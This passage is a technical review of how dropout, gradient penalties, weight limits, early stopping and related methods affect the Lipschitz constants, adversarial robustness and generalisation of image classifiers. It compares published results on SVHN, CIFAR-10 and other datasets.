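
1. Each unit is switched off with probability q, independently of the others, so its output becomes zero.
2. The outputs of the remaining units are multiplied by 1/(1 − q), which keeps each unit's average output the same.
3. The thinned network makes its prediction, and the weights change to reduce its loss.
4. All the units come back on, and the next example gets a new random selection.

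After training, every unit stays on and the rescaling stops. Helmbold and Long (2016) note in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* that dropout during training amounts to adding zero-mean noise to every unit.

The linear score used earlier, 3x₁ − 4x₂, is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 at the point (0.6, 0.1). Dropping each input with probability 0.5 and doubling those that remain gives four equally likely scores: 2.8 with both inputs, 3.6 with only the first, −0.8 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The average is still 1.4, but the score now has a variance of 1.8² + 0.4² = 3.4.

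### A penalty that depends on the data

The cross-entropy loss curves upwards as the score changes, so noise in the score raises the average loss. The rise acts as a penalty on the weights. For a two-class linear classifier, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, approximate it as half the curvature of the loss times the variance of the score:

$$R\approx\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j w_j^2x_{ij}^2$$

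Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of one of the classes for example i, w_j is a weight and x_ij is the input it multiplies. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty adds up the squared weights, whereas dropout penalises a weight more heavily when its input is large and the prediction is uncertain. In the example above, the formula gives a penalty of 0.270, close to the exact value of 0.267.

For linear regression the formula is exact, with a curvature of 1. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) describes the result as a separate ℓ2 penalty on each weight, with strength 1/p − 1, where p is the probability of keeping a unit. Yang and colleagues used dropout rates of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which give strengths of 1 and 0.25. By this measure, they regularised the SVHN networks four times as strongly as the CIFAR-10 networks.

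### Why the constant may fall

In a linear classifier, smaller weights mean a lower Lipschitz constant. A similar argument applies to the hidden layers of a network. If a layer's units have outputs h_j, noise in that layer raises the loss by approximately

$$\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j h_j^2\;J_j^{\top}HJ_j$$

where J_j lists how fast each logit changes with unit j, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) concludes from an analysis of this kind that dropout favours small hidden outputs and small Jacobians from the hidden layers to the output. The network's slope at an input is the slope from the input to a hidden layer multiplied by the slope from there to the output. Reducing the second factor makes the network smoother unless the first grows to compensate.

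Some experimental evidence supports this. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with dropout before each block and before the last layer. As the dropout rate rose, a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant fell. This doesn't prove that the constant fell, but it is consistent with the argument.

### Why it need not

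Dropout penalises the size of a unit's contribution to the score, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on how fast that contribution changes with the input. In the linear example, the weight of −4 accounts for more than half of the ℓ∞ constant of 7, but only 0.16 of the variance of 3.4, because its input is 0.1. Dropout therefore barely penalises this weight, even though it matters most to an attacker, who can change a dark pixel as easily as a bright one.

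Helmbold and Long prove a general version of this for deep networks. If one input feature is halved throughout the dataset, a network can double its weights on that feature and have the same dropout penalty, even though its slope with respect to the feature has doubled.

Dropout may not keep a weight finite. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) shows that any single weight of a linear classifier can grow without limit while the dropout penalty stays bounded. For example, if the only input is 1 and the dropout rate is 0.5, dropout changes the score from w to either 2w or 0. As w grows, the exact penalty approaches ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, whereas an ℓ2 penalty would keep growing with w².

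The penalty is much larger when contributions conflict. Multiplying both weights in the two-input example by ten raises the exact penalty from 0.27 to 2.17, because dropping the first input now turns a confident score of 14 into −8. (The approximate formula gives only 0.0001, and Wager and colleagues warn that it underestimates the penalty for very confident predictions.) Dropout can therefore discourage large logits, which would lower the measured constant without necessarily making any prediction more robust.

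In networks with hidden layers the penalty can also be negative. Helmbold and Long give an example with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and weights that are all 1. For the input (1, −1) the full network outputs 0, so if the target is 8 the squared loss is 64. With a dropout rate of 0.5 on the inputs and hidden units, some of the thinned networks output 4 or 8, which lowers the average loss to 54. In this case dropout favours weights that make the output vary.

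The thinned networks can also be rougher than the full one. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) proves that a dropout layer with rate q has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − q) during training, which is 2 at a rate of 0.5. After training, the layer passes its inputs through unchanged, so its constant is 1. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) concludes that it is difficult to predict analytically how dropout and an explicit limit on each layer's constant jointly affect generalisation.

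### Ten networks with and without dropout

Yang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on each of two datasets, with and without dropout. The Lipschitz constants again come from the ten-step search around test points (ℓ∞ norm for inputs, ℓ1 for outputs), and the attack is ten-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. Each cell gives the value without dropout, then with it. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

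| Training | Constant | Clean test | Robust test | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN, rate 0.5** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 149.82 → 152.38 | 95.85 → 96.66 | 2.66 → 1.52 | 4.15 → 3.34 | 0.87 → 1.22 |
| AT | 16.51 → 11.68 | 91.68 → 93.05 | 54.17 → 57.90 | 5.11 → −0.14 | 25.74 → 6.48 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 23.17 → 17.59 | 92.39 → 95.19 | 51.39 → 55.22 | 6.86 → 1.90 | 36.02 → 11.30 |
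| TRADES, β = 3 | 10.15 → 4.99 | 91.85 → 94.00 | 54.37 → 62.41 | 7.48 → 0.48 | 33.33 → 7.91 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 5.20 → 3.30 | 91.83 → 93.46 | 58.12 → 63.24 | 5.35 → 0.45 | 23.88 → 5.97 |
| **CIFAR-10, rate 0.2** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 425.71 → 384.48 | 93.81 → 93.87 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 6.19 → 6.13 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| AT | 26.23 → 31.59 | 83.51 → 85.20 | 43.51 → 43.07 | 16.33 → 14.51 | 49.94 → 44.05 |
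| RST, λ = 2 | 23.80 → 34.45 | 83.87 → 85.49 | 41.75 → 40.24 | 15.86 → 14.00 | 43.54 → 33.07 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 → 14.69 | 85.55 → 86.43 | 46.63 → 49.01 | 14.23 → 12.59 | 47.67 → 35.03 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 → 8.13 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 14.47 → 11.91 | 42.65 → 26.49 |

On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES at β = 6 lowered the local Lipschitz constant by 38%, raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points and shrank the robust gap by 16 points. With AT and RST on the same dataset, dropout made the networks less smooth and slightly less robust, but it still narrowed their robust gaps.

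Yang and colleagues report that dropout sometimes makes the classifiers smoother. Elsewhere they write that it lowers the local Lipschitz constant of all methods, but in their figures it does not do so for AT or RST on CIFAR-10, or for ordinary training on SVHN.

The local Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions in all nine pairs where both changed. In the tenth pair, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had no robustness to lose. The generalisation gaps didn't follow the constant, since the robust gap narrowed in all eight robustly trained pairs, whether the network became smoother or rougher. Clean accuracy rose with dropout and the clean gap narrowed in all ten pairs. Among the robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, the two that became rougher gained the most clean accuracy, 1.7 points for AT and 1.6 for RST, compared with 0.9 and 0.2 for the two TRADES networks.

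In this experiment, smoothness tracks robust test accuracy, as the margin rule predicts, but not clean accuracy or either gap. The agreement in all nine cases is weaker evidence than nine independent tests would give, because all four robust methods on SVHN responded the same way, as did the two settings of TRADES on CIFAR-10. The 0.44-point fall for AT on CIFAR-10 is also within the sampling error of 10,000 test images.

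For all eight robustly trained pairs, dropout changes robust accuracy in the same direction under the multi-targeted attack as under PGD. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report that dropout raised robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack from 46.05% to 49.72% for TRADES with β = 6, and lowered it from 42.11% to 41.31% for AT. The robust gaps in their table for this attack are identical to those for PGD and seem to have been copied over, so they don't provide a second check.

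### Why AT and RST might have become rougher

One possible explanation is how the training attack treats dropout. If dropout stays on during the PGD search, each step attacks a different thinned network, and the final perturbation may be weak against the full network. Training on weaker attacks should produce a rougher network with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as happened with AT and RST on CIFAR-10. The public TRADES code, which Yang and colleagues used, turns dropout off during the search. They don't say whether they did the same for AT and RST.

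This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the same two methods became smoother and more robust on SVHN. Overfitting may have been the bigger problem there, since Yang and colleagues describe random crops and flips for CIFAR-10 but mention no data augmentation for SVHN. The higher dropout rate would also have regularised more strongly.

### How much of the narrower gap is lower training accuracy?

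The table below splits each change in the robust gap into a change in training accuracy and a change in test accuracy.

| Training | Robust training accuracy (%) | Change in training accuracy | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AT | 79.91 → 64.38 | −15.53 | +3.73 |
| SVHN, RST | 87.41 → 66.52 | −20.89 | +3.83 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | 87.70 → 70.32 | −17.38 | +8.04 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 82.00 → 69.21 | −12.79 | +5.12 |
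| CIFAR-10, AT | 93.45 → 87.12 | −6.33 | −0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, RST | 85.29 → 73.31 | −11.98 | −1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 3 | 94.30 → 84.04 | −10.26 | +2.38 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 91.23 → 78.81 | −12.42 | +3.74 |

Lower training accuracy accounts for at least two-thirds of the narrowing of the gap in every row. It accounts for all of the narrowing for AT and RST on CIFAR-10, where robust test accuracy also fell. In the other six rows, dropout improved robust test accuracy, which accounts for the rest of the narrowing.

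The clean gap, by contrast, narrowed by 1.82 points for AT on CIFAR-10, and 1.69 of those points came from higher test accuracy. Dropout therefore improved generalisation to clean images in that network, even though the network became rougher.

### Single runs and the missing comparison

Each network was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The constants of the two SVHN networks trained with AT and no dropout differ by 27%. Dropout lowered the constant by 29% compared with one of them, but by 10% compared with the other, whose constant was 13.03. The 20% rise for AT on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the 27% difference between those two networks. The 45% rise for RST and the falls of 34% and 38% for TRADES are larger, but only repeated runs could show how reliable they are.

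A second NeurIPS reviewer also wanted dropout compared with early stopping, which Rice and colleagues had found hard to beat but had not tested against dropout. The two techniques may well solve the same problem, since both can keep a network from fitting the attacked training images too closely. If so, dropout would add little to a network stopped at its best epoch. One could test this by training each network several times with and without dropout, choosing the stopping point on separate validation images, and comparing robust test accuracy and the local Lipschitz constant at that point.

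### Dropout against a failure of single-step training

Dropout has a clearer benefit when adversarial training uses only one attack step. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu (2020) studied how this less computationally demanding form of training fails. They tracked the ratio of the loss on attacked images to the loss on the same images without an attack. On MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then fell below 1 after about 2,000 updates, meaning the attack was making the images easier to classify. With multi-step training, the ratio rose and levelled off.

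Vivek and Babu attribute this failure, gradient masking, to early overfitting on the one-step attack. Earlier researchers had tried dropout without much success, but they had put it only after the fully connected layers near the output. Vivek and Babu put it after every non-linear layer, including the convolutional ones. In their MNIST experiments, this made the network far more robust to PGD than the usual placement. The best fixed rate was 0.4, and higher rates reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

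Since the best rate depends on the network, they start with a high rate P and lower it steadily during training:

$$q_t=\max\Big(0,\ P\Big(1-\frac{t}{rT}\Big)\Big)$$

Here t is the current update, T is the total number of updates and r is the fraction of training after which dropout ends. On CIFAR-10 they used P = 0.5, r = 0.5 and 100 epochs, so the rate was 0.25 at epoch 25 and zero from epoch 50. The results below are for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with seven-step PGD.

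| Training | Clean (%) | One-step attack (%) | PGD (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 94.04 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 159 |
| Single-step with dropout schedule | 82.01 | 51.99 | 45.66 | 187 |
| Multi-step AT | 85.70 | 53.96 | 47.23 | 820 |
| TRADES | 87.20 | 56.34 | 50.03 | 1,558 |

The figures for the dropout schedule are averages over three runs, and its PGD accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.26 points. The schedule came close to multi-step AT in less than a quarter of the time per epoch, but it matched multi-step AT less closely on other datasets. Under 40-step PGD, it reached 88.51% on MNIST, against 92.08% for multi-step AT, and 69.51% on Fashion-MNIST, against 75.18%. Vivek and Babu's description of the two as "on par" is therefore generous.

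The paper's main results include the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest one that succeeds, but not Lipschitz constants. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.10 for plain single-step training, 0.71 with the dropout schedule and 0.88 for multi-step AT. The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant estimates the same distance, so the network's slope probably fell relative to its margins. However, clean accuracy fell by 12 points, so the schedule improved only robust accuracy. It also repaired a training method that had failed completely, which is a different task from improving one that already works.

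### Later work

Dropout is still used in adversarial training, at least for vision transformers. *MIMIR* (2023) reports that dropout had a significant effect on robustness when adversarially training CaiT, a transformer designed to be very deep, and conjectures that this is because dropout limits overfitting.

A related technique, stochastic depth or DropPath, skips whole residual branches instead of single units. If a block computes x + g(x), its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 1 plus that of g, but skipping g leaves a constant of exactly 1. Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, skip deeper blocks more often to control the network's effective Lipschitz constant. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, they report better robust accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack than a baseline, with almost the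 same clean accuracy and less computation. As with dropout, skipping blocks during training can make the full network smoother only through its effect on the learned weights.

Papers on fast adversarial training still cite dropout scheduling, including *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), but citations don't show that anyone still trains networks this way. The newer experiments on transformers also can't show whether TRADES would still differ from the other two methods on CIFAR-10 if the runs were repeated.

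## Which other regularisers control smoothness, and do they improve generalisation?

Dropout changes the local Lipschitz constant only through its effect on the weights. Other regularisers act on smoothness more directly, by penalising the network's slope at the training images or by limiting the size of the weight matrices. Methods designed to stop robust overfitting may also make a network smoother. Any of these methods could raise test accuracy for reasons unrelated to smoothness, so its results support a link between smoothness and generalisation only if someone also measured the local Lipschitz constant.

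### Penalties on the loss around each image

Gradient regularisation adds the size of the loss gradient at each training image to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*\big]$$

Here ℓ(x) is short for ℓ(f(x), y). Finlay and colleagues derive the penalty from adversarial training with a single attack step. If an attacker moves x by a small distance ε in direction d, the loss becomes

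$$\ell(x+\varepsilon d)=\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,d\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)+O(\varepsilon^2)$$

The attacker chooses d to maximise the middle term. Under ℓ∞, this means moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the term becomes ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under ℓ2, it becomes ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. For small ε, training on the attacked image is therefore almost the same as training on the clean image with this term added as a penalty.

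Minimising the penalty normally takes a second pass of backpropagation. Finlay and colleagues avoid the second pass by estimating the gradient's size from two values of the loss, using (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h with h = 0.001.

The derivation leaves out the curvature of the loss. Suppose that along one direction the loss is 0.1 + 2,000t², where t is the distance from the image. The gradient at t = 0 is zero, so the penalty is zero, but at t = 0.03 the loss has risen by 1.8. Finlay and colleagues warn that even the largest gradient over all the training images can greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant, because the steepest point may lie between images.

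Local linearity regularisation, which Chongli Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, targets the missing part. It searches the ball for the point where the loss differs most from its straight-line approximation:

$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

If δ* is the perturbation that the search finds, training minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(x)+\mu\,|\delta^{*\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|\big]$$

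In the example above, γ is 1.8, so this method penalises the rise that gradient regularisation misses. But it can miss a steep straight slope. Suppose the loss is 2 + 60a + 10b², where a and b are movements in two directions, and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius of 0.03. The loss departs most from a straight line at δ*, where a = 0 and b = ±0.03, which gives γ = 0.009. The gradient at the image points entirely along a, so its product with δ* is zero, and so is the last term. Yet moving by 0.03 along a raises the loss by 1.8.

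Both penalties also act on the loss, which is nearly flat wherever the network is confident, even if the logits are changing quickly. They apply only around training images.

In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training and gradient regularisation both lowered the local Lipschitz constant around test images and raised robust test accuracy compared with ordinary training. However, clean test accuracy fell, and the gaps between training and test accuracy widened for both clean and adversarial images. The results therefore support the claim that smoothness improves generalisation only when generalisation is measured by robust test accuracy. Adversarial training also had twice the robust test accuracy of gradient regularisation with about the same local Lipschitz constant, so most of the difference between them must come from something other than local smoothness.

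### Limits on the weights

The product of the layers' norms bounds the network's global Lipschitz constant, so keeping the largest singular value of every weight matrix below a limit bounds that constant, as long as the other components have finite Lipschitz constants too. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares several ways to enforce this limit.

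Weight decay multiplies each matrix by 1 − λη at every step, where η is the learning rate. Whether this enforces a limit depends on how much each update can add. With the optimiser Muon, an update raises a matrix's largest singular value w by at most η. Growth and decay balance when

$$w=(1-\lambda\eta)\,w+\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac1\lambda$$

So a decay of 0.1 keeps w at or below 10 if it starts in that range. AdamW, the more common optimiser, has no such limit on its updates, so weight decay does not guarantee this bound with AdamW.

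Spectral normalisation scales a whole matrix down when its largest singular value exceeds a limit. With a limit of 2, singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 become 2, 0.5 and 0.25. A spectral cap lowers only the values above the limit, giving 2, 1 and 0.5. Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap by applying x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all the singular values at once, which takes only matrix multiplications.

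Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need further changes. Standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Residual connections, which add a block's output g(x) to its input x, can also double the constant at every layer even if g has a constant of 1. After 12 layers, the bound would be 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average over N layers instead:

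$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,g(x)$$

This has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if g does. They also rescale attention and remove layer normalisation, which resets the size of the activations.

They tested the result on 145-million-parameter transformers trained on internet text. Accuracy below is the share of validation tokens (words or parts of words) that the network predicted correctly.

| Limit on each matrix | Upper bound on the constant | Training tokens | Validation accuracy |
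|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard design) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1, by spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8, by spectral cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16, by spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Keeping the bound small enough to be informative reduced accuracy by almost half. A network that matched the standard design needed four times as much text and a bound too large to guarantee anything. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the standard network. It is therefore probably far smoother than its bound suggests, although small activations don't imply small slopes.

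In smaller experiments, on CIFAR-10 and a small collection of Shakespeare's text, Newhouse and colleagues got their lowest validation loss with constrained networks. The best Shakespeare transformer had a Lipschitz bound of 6.02 and a loss of 1.20, while tightening the bound to below 2 raised the loss to 1.29. So an intermediate level of constraint worked best on unperturbed data.

They also attacked two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, one trained using Muon with a spectral cap and the other using AdamW with weight decay. Their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8, respectively. Both had a clean accuracy of about 45%, but the constrained network was more accurate under large ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images. The optimisers also differed, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

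In all these experiments, Newhouse and colleagues computed upper bounds on the global Lipschitz constant but did not measure the local one. The local constant could have stayed the same while the bound fell, so the results provide no evidence about local smoothness. Tight weight limits also do not guarantee good robust accuracy on new images, as Prach and Lampert's networks showed.

### Early stopping and its rivals

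Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks to study robust overfitting. Their standard set-up was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They recorded the best robust test accuracy in any epoch and the average over the last five epochs. For the table below, they used a larger, wide residual network for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and for ImageNet they continued training a published robust network.

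| Dataset and attack radius | Robust test accuracy, best → final (%) | Clean test accuracy at those points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 → 54.4 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 → 48.6 | 86.1 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 → 68.9 | 88.7 → 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 → 21.4 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 → 14.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 |

On the smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so tracking only clean accuracy would miss the problem. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor changes in network size prevented it. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at both points in training, but still lost several percentage points by the end.

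Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy gives a slightly optimistic figure. To check how much this matters, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop. The ResNet-18 then reached 53.1% robust test accuracy, against 53.3% at its best epoch.

They then compared early stopping with other remedies for overfitting on the same architecture, after tuning the strength of each. These included an ℓ1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares; cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each image; and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

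| Remedy | Best robust test accuracy (%) | Final robust test accuracy (%) | Final clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 | 81.8 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 84.1 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 | 84.3 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 83.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 76.7 |
| Extra images with predicted labels | 59.8 | 52.9 | 77.0 |

(For the ℓ2 penalty, a fuller version of the results gives a final accuracy of 48.6%, but the drop of 8.8 points listed beside it fits 44.8%.)

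No remedy gave a higher final robust accuracy than early stopping. Adding mixup or an ℓ2 penalty to early stopping raised robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which is within the sampling error for 10,000 test images. Early stopping did have a drawback in clean accuracy. Of the five networks in the table that used only the original images, four were trained to the end, and three of those had higher clean accuracy than the early-stopped network.

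The strongest ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties eliminated the gap between robust training and test accuracy, but robust test accuracy was lower. Early stopping narrows the gap by giving lower robust training accuracy and higher robust test accuracy than training to the end.

Early stopping also changes whether adversarial training or TRADES comes out as more robust. On wide residual networks, TRADES had slightly higher robust accuracy at the end of training, at 49.4% against 48.6%. At their best epochs, adversarial training reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. Differences in how much the networks had overfitted when training stopped may therefore explain some of the lead in robust accuracy that Yang and colleagues found for TRADES with β = 6.

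Stopping training early may well give a smoother network, since the exact local Lipschitz constant rose during training in Jordan and Dimakis's very small networks. An ℓ2 penalty raised it further, so we can't safely assume that weight decay smooths a network. Rice and colleagues did not measure Lipschitz constants for any of their remedies, so their results are not evidence of a link between smoothness and generalisation.

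### Extra and generated images

Extra data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 small photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, and drew half of each training batch from them.

The gain depended on choosing the right epoch. Even after training accuracy had levelled off, robust test accuracy fluctuated over a range of almost ten points, so the average over the last five epochs was no better than early stopping with the original data, although the best epoch was 6.5 points higher. Rice and colleagues attribute the difference to this instability rather than to robust overfitting, because the smoothed curve stayed fairly flat.

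Later work replaced collected photographs with images from generative models, which can supply as many as training requires. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, using very large networks and hundreds of millions of generated images. This is far higher than any result in the table, but the networks were also larger and trained for longer.

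Extra training images could improve accuracy by making the network smoother around test points, because each test image would have closer neighbours in the training set. They could also improve it by teaching the network more about what the classes look like. Accuracy figures can't separate these explanations, so without measurements of the local Lipschitz constant, the gains from extra data aren't evidence that smoothness improves generalisation.

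### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Early stopping leaves the cause of robust overfitting unexplained. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data by adversarially training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and leaving out examples according to their loss under attack. Leaving out low-loss examples stopped robust overfitting, but leaving out high-loss examples did not. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss had become low only after the first cut in the learning rate, when the attack on them was no longer hard for the network to resist.

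Discarding those examples would shrink the training set, so Yu and colleagues keep them but prevent their loss from falling too far. When an example's loss drops below a threshold, they raise it by either rescaling it or perturbing the network's weights. They report that this eliminates robust overfitting and improves robust accuracy. Other researchers dispute their explanation and attribute robust overfitting to examples with a high loss.

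The idea of perturbing the weights comes from adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced in 2020. It adds a second attacker, who can change the weights w by a small amount v:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v_k\|\le\gamma\|w_k\|}\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The limit on the weight change v applies to each layer k separately, and γ is typically about 0.005. At each training step, the method attacks the images as usual, moves the weights by v in the direction that raises the loss most, and computes the gradient there. It then removes v and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

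On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255, robust test accuracy rose from about 44% to about 55% at the final epoch, but only from about 53% to about 55% at the best epoch. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reducing robust overfitting, though there is still a gain of two to three points over early stopping.

There is some reason to expect adversarial weight perturbation to make networks smoother too. Gamba and colleagues proved that, for a given size of the first layer, small weight gradients imply small input gradients. But adversarial weight perturbation reduces sensitivity along the worst direction in weight space, which isn't the same as making every weight gradient small. The robust accuracies alone don't show whether the local Lipschitz constant fell. Flatness in weight space also predicted the robust generalisation gap poorly in the experiments of Kim and colleagues.

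Learned smoothing, from Tianlong Chen and colleagues in 2021, trains a network partly on the probabilities that other trained networks give each image, instead of only on the correct label. It also averages the weights over many epochs late in training, so that the final network doesn't depend on where the last few steps landed. Across several datasets and training methods, Chen and colleagues reported gains of 3.7 to 6.7 points in clean test accuracy and 0.2 to 2.0 points in robust test accuracy.

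A lower Lipschitz constant would be hard to interpret here, even if someone measured it. Training on the other networks' probabilities keeps the logits small, which would lower the constant whether or not the network became harder to attack. For example, if the other networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and split the rest equally among nine classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 81, or about 4.4. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows. The published gains are in accuracy, and on their own they don't show whether the network became smoother.

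### A Lipschitz penalty for prototype classifiers

Two methods from 2026 build local smoothness directly into training. For the first, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) studies classifiers that compare an image with one typical example, or prototype, of each class. A network φ turns the image and the prototypes into short lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest prototype.

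If d⁺ is the distance from the image to the correct prototype and d⁻ the distance to the nearest wrong one, the embedding can move by at least

$$\frac{d^- - d^+}{2}$$

before the prediction changes. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L around the image, an attacker must therefore move the image itself by at least this amount divided by L. With distances of 6 and 4 and L = 2, the safe distance is 0.5. As with logits, shrinking all the embeddings would lower L without changing this distance.

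To lower the constant, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image x to get a neighbour x′, and penalise the network if the embeddings of the two are too far apart:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_i\max\Big(0,\ \|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_i')\|^2-L^2\|x_i-x_i'\|^2\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The chosen values were L = 0.032 and λ = 10. The method takes much less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't search for the worst neighbour.

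They compared networks trained with and without the penalty, each with three kinds of classifier on top: prototypes, a linear layer, and a support vector machine, which looks for the linear boundary with the largest margin. Each result is an average over five training/test splits of the training data. They did not include an adversarially trained network in the comparison.

The penalty worked best on MNIST. Under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while all the networks without it fell to nearly zero. The penalty also raised the average ℓ2 distance needed for a successful Carlini–Wagner attack from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, that distance was 0.194 with and without the penalty. For the linear and support-vector classifiers on CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues report a clear gain under small attacks in one part of their paper and no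 gain in another. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, the penalty raised the distance for the prototype classifier from 0.387 to 0.414, which is less than the variation between splits.

They also measured how far the networks stretched the noise, as the average ratio of embedding change to input change on the training pairs:

| λ | MNIST: stretch, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: stretch, clean accuracy | Imagenette: stretch, clean accuracy |
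|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049, 98.47% | 0.200, 78.12% | 0.103, 76.36% |
| 10 | 0.028, 98.32% | 0.081, 75.54% | 0.041, 66.49% |
| 100 | 0.021, 98.08% | 0.034, 67.00% | 0.023, 30.69% |

As the penalty increased, the networks stretched the noise less and clean accuracy fell on all three datasets. On Imagenette, accuracy was 46 points lower with a penalty weight of 100 than with a weight of 1. Within this range, smoother networks generalised worse on clean images. Some of the drop on Imagenette may come from slow training, since Khan and colleagues trained every network for 50 epochs and the constrained ones took longer to converge.

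The stretch ratio is much lower than the local Lipschitz constant because random noise rarely points in the steepest direction. If φ is roughly linear over the range of the noise, the mean squared ratio at an image is the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values divided by the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and a ratio of 0.081, the square root of the sum of squared singular values averages at least 0.081 × 55.4, or 4.5. The embedding has 64 dimensions, so there are at most 64 singular values, and the largest must average at least 4.5/8, or 0.56, which is about 17 times the target of 0.032. The penalty therefore falls far short of enforcing its target in the steepest direction, which is the one an attacker would use.

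Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is only a lower bound and that their robustness results carry no guarantee. Their ratios start at λ = 1, so we can't tell how much smoother the penalised networks were than the unpenalised ones. The paper also doesn't report margins in the embedding or gaps between training and test accuracy. The MNIST results fit the claim for robust accuracy, but they can't confirm it without the local constant.

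They also report that in early experiments they mistakenly let the attack maximise the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. The attack was then partly optimising a term unrelated to the prediction, which made the networks look much more robust than they were.

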